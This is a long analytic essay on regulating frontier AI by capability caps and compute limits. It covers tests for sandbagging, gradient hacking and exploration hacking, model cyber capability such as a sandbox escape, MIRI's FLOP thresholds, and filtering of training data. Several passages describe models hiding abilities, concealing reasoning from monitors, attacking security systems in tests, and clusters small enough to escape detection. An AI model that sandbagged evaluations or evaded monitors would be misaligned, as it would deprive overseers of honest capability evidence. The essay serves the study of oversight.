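For gradient hacking, inspectors can partly avoid this problem by testing for easier skills that gradient hacking requires. They might ask a model to predict whether training it on a given example would make a linear probe for some concept more accurate at a given layer. Inspectors can find the right answer by doing the training and measuring the probe, so they can produce as many worked examples as they need and fine-tune the model on them. To hide its skill at this task from supervised fine-tuning, the model would already need to be able to gradient hack. If the easier skill comes first, as seems likely, inspectors who test regularly during training should see it before the model can hide it. They can also run the same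 tests on smaller versions of the model.

An early warning of this kind is harder to find for exploration hacking, which may require only a simple rule, such as always choosing the shortest answer. The gap between having no relevant skill and having enough may therefore be too narrow for testers to notice.

Scaling up in small steps extends the approach to sandbagging in general. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, no model below 60 can hide what it can do, tests understate a model's ability by at most 5 points when it isn't hiding anything, and each stage of training adds at most 8. If a model known to be below 60 scores 46, its real ability is at most 51 and the next model's is at most 59, so inspectors can trust the next model's score too. Once a model scores 47 or more, the next one could reach 60, so the process has to stop there, with a safety margin of 13 points.

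This breaks the regress, because each model's test relies on a limit established before that model existed. But the chain must start with a model everyone agrees is too weak to hide anything, which today means one well below the frontier. The other numbers also need support. If models can actually start hiding abilities at 50, the chain fails there, and later models could produce low scores that look normal. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as a limitation of its assessment, and such a change would exceed the limit of 8 points per stage.

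The margin must also cover improvements made after the test. Clymer suggests certifying a model for fixed conditions and repeating the tests as tools and training methods improve. This works while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, where people can still withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the margin must allow for anything outsiders might later do with them. Clymer doubts that any group of testers could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community.

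### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Until recently, developers could often argue that their models were safe because the models failed at dangerous tasks. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025, reported that this was becoming difficult. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions on a biology benchmark published that July. Experts with internet access scored about 79%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that their models couldn't do dangerous things while people watched them closely.

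In cybersecurity, the prediction was about right. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as having High cyber capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level. At the next level, Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter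 security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of its agentic uses, including training and tests.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

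The finding that Astra met the threshold didn't depend on Astra's honesty, because people could see the exploits work. The August announcement is closer to what a cap would require. A regulator that treated "cannot rule out" as grounds for refusing a certificate would have refused Astra in August, before anyone had established whether it met the threshold.

OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked dangerous capabilities, so it based its case for release on stronger refusals, monitoring and better alignment. In tests designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". An avoidance plan is meant to remove this reliance on alignment, which it can do only by refusing to certify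 models like Astra.

OpenAI still makes some narrower claims about what Astra can't do. The company says it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the risk of evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the claim that Astra can't hide its reasoning this way as one of several unjustified claims in the system card. The lack of evidence is reassuring only if the tests would have detected hidden reasoning.

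For some of the most serious risks, Anthropic still relies on its models being unable to do the harm. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. This is mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

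This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating an entire assessment, but it passes any mistake about Mythos 5.1 on to Opus 5.5. Small differences between successive models can also add up to a model well beyond the first, unless Anthropic compares each one with the threshold itself. Anthropic was already less confident by June, when it wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that the same judgement about Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

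Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers in AI research, the ability that the regulator's cap forbids. It also says that its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that outside tests support this conclusion. The benchmarks are less informative than they used to be. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* notes that Claude Opus 4.6, in one experimental setup, had already achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a threshold of 100-fold. Zvi complained in July that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, leaving Anthropic to go by "vibes".

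Anthropic also still argues that its models are too weak to deceive it. The first of eight claims in its August *Risk Report* is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, though the report also lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. Most of the other claims concern misalignment and how well Anthropic could contain it, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend only on the models being too weak. In July Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, and in September it described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

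### Between a useful floor and a safe ceiling

If the most capable general models are too strong for inability arguments, an avoidance plan has to permit weaker or narrower models that are still useful. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz uses "Goldilocks Zone" for the range of ability in which a system is strong enough to be useful but weak enough to be safe. He treats ability as having many separate dimensions, so a system could be very strong on some and deliberately weak on others.

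One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on tissue samples. It would need to understand the scientific literature, design experiments and correct accidents. It should not be good at modelling human psychology, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself out of the laboratory. People should also be able to interrupt the system before it does unacceptable damage, in case the limits are wrong. Mateusz expects people could usually interrupt a system somewhat above the safe ceiling, which gives a second margin of safety.

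Drug research and computer engineering are separate subjects, but the abilities Mateusz would forbid in a software assistant, self-improvement and deliberately inserting backdoors, overlap heavily with writing and checking code. He calls a domain high-risk when its beneficial abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones, and his example is software for life-critical systems. He also excludes automating alignment research as a whole, because people don't understand it well enough to bound the effects, though some subtasks that people can check might be suitable.

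His best evidence that an AI can be strong in some abilities and weak in others is AlphaFold, which has become very useful in biology but wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He also mentions that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe optimally. Such gaps are a poor basis for a certificate, because developers didn't choose them and may close them in the next model.

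Anthropic has since tried to create a gap by holding back a model's cyber ability. According to Zvi, it deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model couldn't string exploits together as well as the more capable Mythos 5. But on the dangerous tasks, it was still closer to Mythos 5 than to its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Zvi expected the approach to help only briefly. Two months later, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. This suggests that leaving out the obvious training material isn't enough to hold cyber ability down when a model's general ability keeps rising, though a more determined effort might have worked.

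Mateusz's open questions include whether the zone exists, how large it is, and how to measure it. To be certified, a system must also remain too weak to hide a forbidden ability from the inspectors. AlphaFold clearly meets this condition, but a general assistant that can plan a long project and anticipate what its user wants may already have much of what it needs to plan to fail a test on purpose.

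### How the height of the cap changes the work

The regulator in the running example wants to forbid autonomous frontier AI research and allow everything short of it. The weak-model argument would be enough if systems could do that research before they could hide the ability. At OpenAI, the order seems to have been the reverse. GPT-6 Astra could already sandbag undetected when told to, and OpenAI released no model with even a High rating for AI self-improvement until GPT-6.2 Astra. A sandbagging model could have distorted the tests behind the ratings, so the order isn't certain. But if it is right, a cap at frontier research permits systems that can deceive the inspectors.

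To certify those systems, inspectors would need to rule out exploration hacking while training them on real research, and perhaps read their internals. This requires only a limited part of alignment research, but much of that part isn't ready.

With a much lower cap, inspectors could use ordinary tests, a helpful-only version of the model and a safety margin. They wouldn't need to know what the model values or persuade it to cooperate. They would still need research on deception to estimate how capable a model must be before it can deceive a test, though they could do much of that research with model organisms and weaker systems. But the public would have to give up many of the best general assistants of 2026 and use older ones and specialised tools instead.

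Even under a very low cap, a developer could submit a strong model that imitates a weak one, by accident or on purpose. To tell the two apart, the inspector needs evidence that the model can't influence, such as a record of how much computation went into training it.

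## Limiting training inputs instead of measuring capability

A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't change how much computation its developers used to train it. An avoidance plan could therefore regulate a model's training inputs instead of measuring its capability. Inspectors would count chips, read training code and check data, and the model couldn't affect their findings.

Most plans limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a typical language model, this is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. Developers choose both numbers in advance, so they can calculate the total before training starts. A FLOP threshold is a legal limit on that total.

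### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team at MIRI worked out this approach in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
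| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the developer must disclose all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques, and inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

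The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so that the ban can apply before any harm occurs. Enforcers then only have to show that a training run was too large.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft agreement doesn't limit capability directly, even though the team would have preferred to. People learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain. This differs from critics' usual objection to capability caps, because even a perfect test of a finished model would come after the dangerous step of training it. Better elicitation or interpretability therefore wouldn't remove the need for an earlier limit.

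### Sixteen chips for two years

The agreement would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals have that many. In practice, each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, if its owner uses low-precision arithmetic and gets half the chip's theoretical speed. For the largest unmonitored cluster:

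16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days

The same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so small experiments remain easy. A banned run would take two years of continuous work, which someone might notice.

Larger hidden clusters are much more dangerous. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. According to the draft agreement, intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but it's unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

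Declared data centres are easy to find, but one with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in less than three hours, so occasional visits aren't enough. The draft suggests measuring power use, rerunning declared work to see whether the results match, and restricting the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

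Inspectors who receive a finished model also need to know that the training records belong to it. A developer could submit the records of a small run with the weights of a large one. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes a possible solution called attested training, in which chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to train a model. This would also help inspectors detect a strong model that imitates a weak one, because the proof wouldn't depend on the model's behavior in tests.

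### Why 10²⁴?

A FLOP limit meets the critics' objection only if there is good reason to think that models below it lack the forbidden ability. MIRI says that nobody knows how much computation is needed to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It says that adopting the threshold would mean "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and that illicit research afterwards won't make 10²² FLOP enough.

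For Aguirre's kind of guarantee, someone would have to attach a probability to that gamble and give a reason for it. One possible source is scaling laws, which describe how a model's average error in predicting text falls as training computation rises. A simple version is

*L* = *a* + *b* / *C*ᶜ

where *L* is the error, *C* is the computation in FLOP, and researchers estimate the constants *a*, *b* and *c* from smaller training runs. The curve can predict the error of a large model quite well, but it doesn't say how low the error must be before a model can run a research programme. Researchers can link computation to benchmark scores instead, although they then have to show that the benchmark resembles real research. Both methods also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

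The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses scaling laws to estimate how much computation transformative AI might require. The framework gives an upper bound, an amount that should be enough, so Epoch AI shifts its estimates downwards. A safe threshold needs a lower bound, an amount that is certainly too little.

Biology doesn't give an obvious lower bound either. If the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it has done about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The draft agreement notes that people learn from far less data than modern AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. However, evolution prepared the brain for learning, and nobody knows how to train an AI system that efficiently.

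The best evidence for the threshold is probably the models that developers have already trained near it. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. All three are above the limit, and their weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can retrain them and look for hidden abilities. If one of them could do frontier research unaided, somebody would probably have found out.

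This is still evidence about capability, so the threshold requires some measurement, but that measurement is easier than the one critics have in mind. Researchers can study a few older models for years, with full access to their weights. They can then apply the result to every new model trained with the same methods and less computation, without certifying each one separately. They also don't have to rely on tests of the strongest models, which are the most likely to detect that they are being tested.

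Under the agreement, the technical body may also test models that developers train within the limits, to see whether the thresholds need to change. A lower bound on ability is useful here because one alarming success is enough to show that a threshold is too high. A model's failure on a test would do harm only if the body took it as a reason to raise a threshold. Negotiators could prevent that by allowing the body to use test results to lower thresholds but never to raise them, though the draft doesn't include this restriction.

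### What the same limit buys three years later

Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. The draft agreement uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in 27 days.

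The true rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the threefold estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pre-training. The paper analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the most compute-efficient models at each date and estimates a yearly improvement of 16 to 60 times.

| Yearly improvement | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after three years | Time 16 H100s would need to match the original 10²⁴ |
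|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 days |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | About 4 hours |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | About 5 minutes |

The last two rows aren't forecasts. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a model that already exists, and the developer catching up may be able to learn from that model's outputs or published methods. Reaching an ability that no model has yet could be much harder. The agreement would also restrict the research behind these gains, so progress would continue at the old rate for three more years only if the restrictions failed.

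Estimates of the rate vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress but disputed MIRI's method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data.

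If so, inspectors would have to examine data as closely as algorithms. The draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods it regulates, and inspectors see the data for monitored runs. But a company could build an excellent collection of worked solutions for an ordinary commercial purpose, without doing anything that looks like restricted AI research. A later training run could then use that collection to produce a more capable model with the same FLOP.

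The limit also weakens somewhat before it takes effect. MIRI expected the agreement to begin one or two years after publication, and its May 2026 *Summary* repeats the original numbers. At threefold progress, a run at the limit in late 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2025 standards, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. At 16- to 60-fold progress, it is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

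A sudden advance could be harder to handle than steady progress. According to an estimate cited in the draft agreement, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If negotiators had set the limit ten times lower than they thought necessary, that margin would be just enough for two years in which the computation needed fell threefold each year. One such year plus an advance as large as the transformer would exceed the margin more than twofold, possibly before regulators knew about the advance.

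### Restricting research as well as computation

Because of this erosion, the agreement restricts research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers.

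MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A determined intelligence service might follow the work of many of them, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be far harder to catch. Although monitoring scientists doesn't require understanding a model's internals, many people would find it harder to accept than testing software.

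AI systems can also do research, which brings back part of the original problem. If a permitted model could do frontier research, its owner could have it search for better algorithms on chips supposedly running only an approved product. MIRI acknowledges that the research restrictions would become harder to verify if this ability were widespread. Enforcing the FLOP limit over time therefore depends on permitted models lacking the ability that the regulator in the running example wants to forbid.

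New models trained below a sound threshold would lack the capability. Older models are the problem, because the agreement lets people keep using any model trained before it started. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights, and MIRI sees no feasible way to stop people from using them.

MIRI justified this exemption by writing in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer simply by running. This judgement about capability in effect certified every model then in existence, and it was reasonable at the time. Since then, OpenAI has released a model that it rates as High for AI self-improvement. An agreement signed in late 2026 with the same exemption would leave that model in use, and a regulator would have to decide whether it and similar models could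 do frontier research.

The exemption also allows further training, and 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on roughly 170 billion tokens. Researchers have restored hidden abilities with a few hundred examples or fewer, so an owner could easily bring out any abilities hidden in an older model, and could probably teach it a good deal more. Anyone judging whether older models are safe has to consider what they could do after that training.

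MIRI's draft agreement warns that if governments wait until dangerous systems exist, they will have to control the use of models as well as their training. An input limit can replace capability certificates only while existing models are still safe to leave in use.

A regulator who has missed that moment could apply an input rule to older models too, permitting only those trained with less than a certain amount of computation or released before a certain date. Companies could comply by switching off any closed models that didn't qualify. The regulator would still have to judge which generation of models was harmless when choosing the cut-off, but years of public use would support that judgement. The public would lose the newest assistants, much as it would under a very low capability cap.

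### Plans that cap inputs and abilities together

Other avoidance plans also limit computation, though some rely on the limit more than others. The main provision of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty is a global cap on training computation, so the treaty depends heavily on the cap being set at the right level.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any AI output, a thousand times MIRI's training threshold. It also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running models, about 100,000 H100s at the rate used above. The speed limit addresses a gap in rules that limit only training, because a trained model can often do more if its owner lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at once.

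Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks a limit on computation can probably stop a runaway to superintelligence, but that it would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous human-level systems. The plan therefore adds other rules for systems below the limit. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for harm even if they weren't at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Later, they would also need licences, with stricter requirements for more capable systems.

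A developer who claims that a system is weak is making an inability argument, with all the difficulties that involves. But a mistake would matter less than under a plan that relied on the certificate alone, because the limit on computation would still apply even if the developer wrongly persuaded a court that the system was weak. Whether that limit is enough depends on how much a system can do with 10²⁷ FLOP, which by Aguirre's own account could be a great deal.

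*A Narrow Path* combines oversight of computing with rules about what AI systems may do, including a rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. The rule applies to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and exempts ordinary software that people write by hand. A regulator can tell whether the rule covers a system from how it was made, without testing it, but has to watch what the system does to enforce the rule. Using an AI coding assistant to fix a bug in training software may or may not break the rule, so the regulator needs a definition of improvement as well as a way to detect it.

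### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering a model's training data can limit which subjects it learns about, while a cap on computation limits how much it can learn overall. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. By the formula above, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval under MIRI's agreement.

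Their filter first flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. These documents made up about 8% of the main training data. The stronger version removed everything flagged. A weaker version used a small language model to review flagged documents in the last stage of training, and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

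On the standard set of multiple-choice questions, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a test in which the model rated each answer separately. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline.

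O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text undid the suppression but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

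The speed of recovery helps inspectors tell hidden abilities from new ones. If a model gains an ability after a handful of examples, it probably had most of it already, while an ability that takes thousands of steps to appear is more likely to be new. In the unlearning experiments described earlier, hidden knowledge came back within 16 steps. Filtered models show inspectors how a model behaves under elicitation when it really doesn't know something, which model organisms with hidden abilities can't show.

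The training record also provides evidence before anyone runs a test. Suppose an inspector knows that the training data contained almost nothing relevant to a forbidden ability, and therefore estimates a 1% chance that the model has it. Even if a model with the ability would hide it 95% of the time, the chance is still about 1% after a test in which the model doesn't show the ability. That low figure comes from the training data, so a model can't affect it by sandbagging.

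The inspector would need good reasons for those starting odds. Filters miss documents, and a capable model may work out a missing fact from others it has learned. The fine-tuning experiments also show only how well these attacks worked, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could recover more. They point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. Good data may be harder to get, since the public collection of questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

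Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and then given the passage. An assistant with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter removed, so a certificate would have to cover its tools as well as its weights.

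O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Frontier AI research seems closer to the second group because it draws on programming, mathematics and planning, which appear throughout the data. The regulator in the running example also wants an assistant that writes software and answers questions about machine learning, which a developer can't build after deleting everything on those subjects. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tried to hold back Claude Opus 5's cyber ability.

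A developer could still remove narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how companies train their largest models. The assistant would then have to rediscover those methods or find them in documents its users supplied. That might considerably slow a system that was a mediocre researcher, but a system that could do frontier research unaided would, almost by definition, be good at working out methods nobody had taught it.
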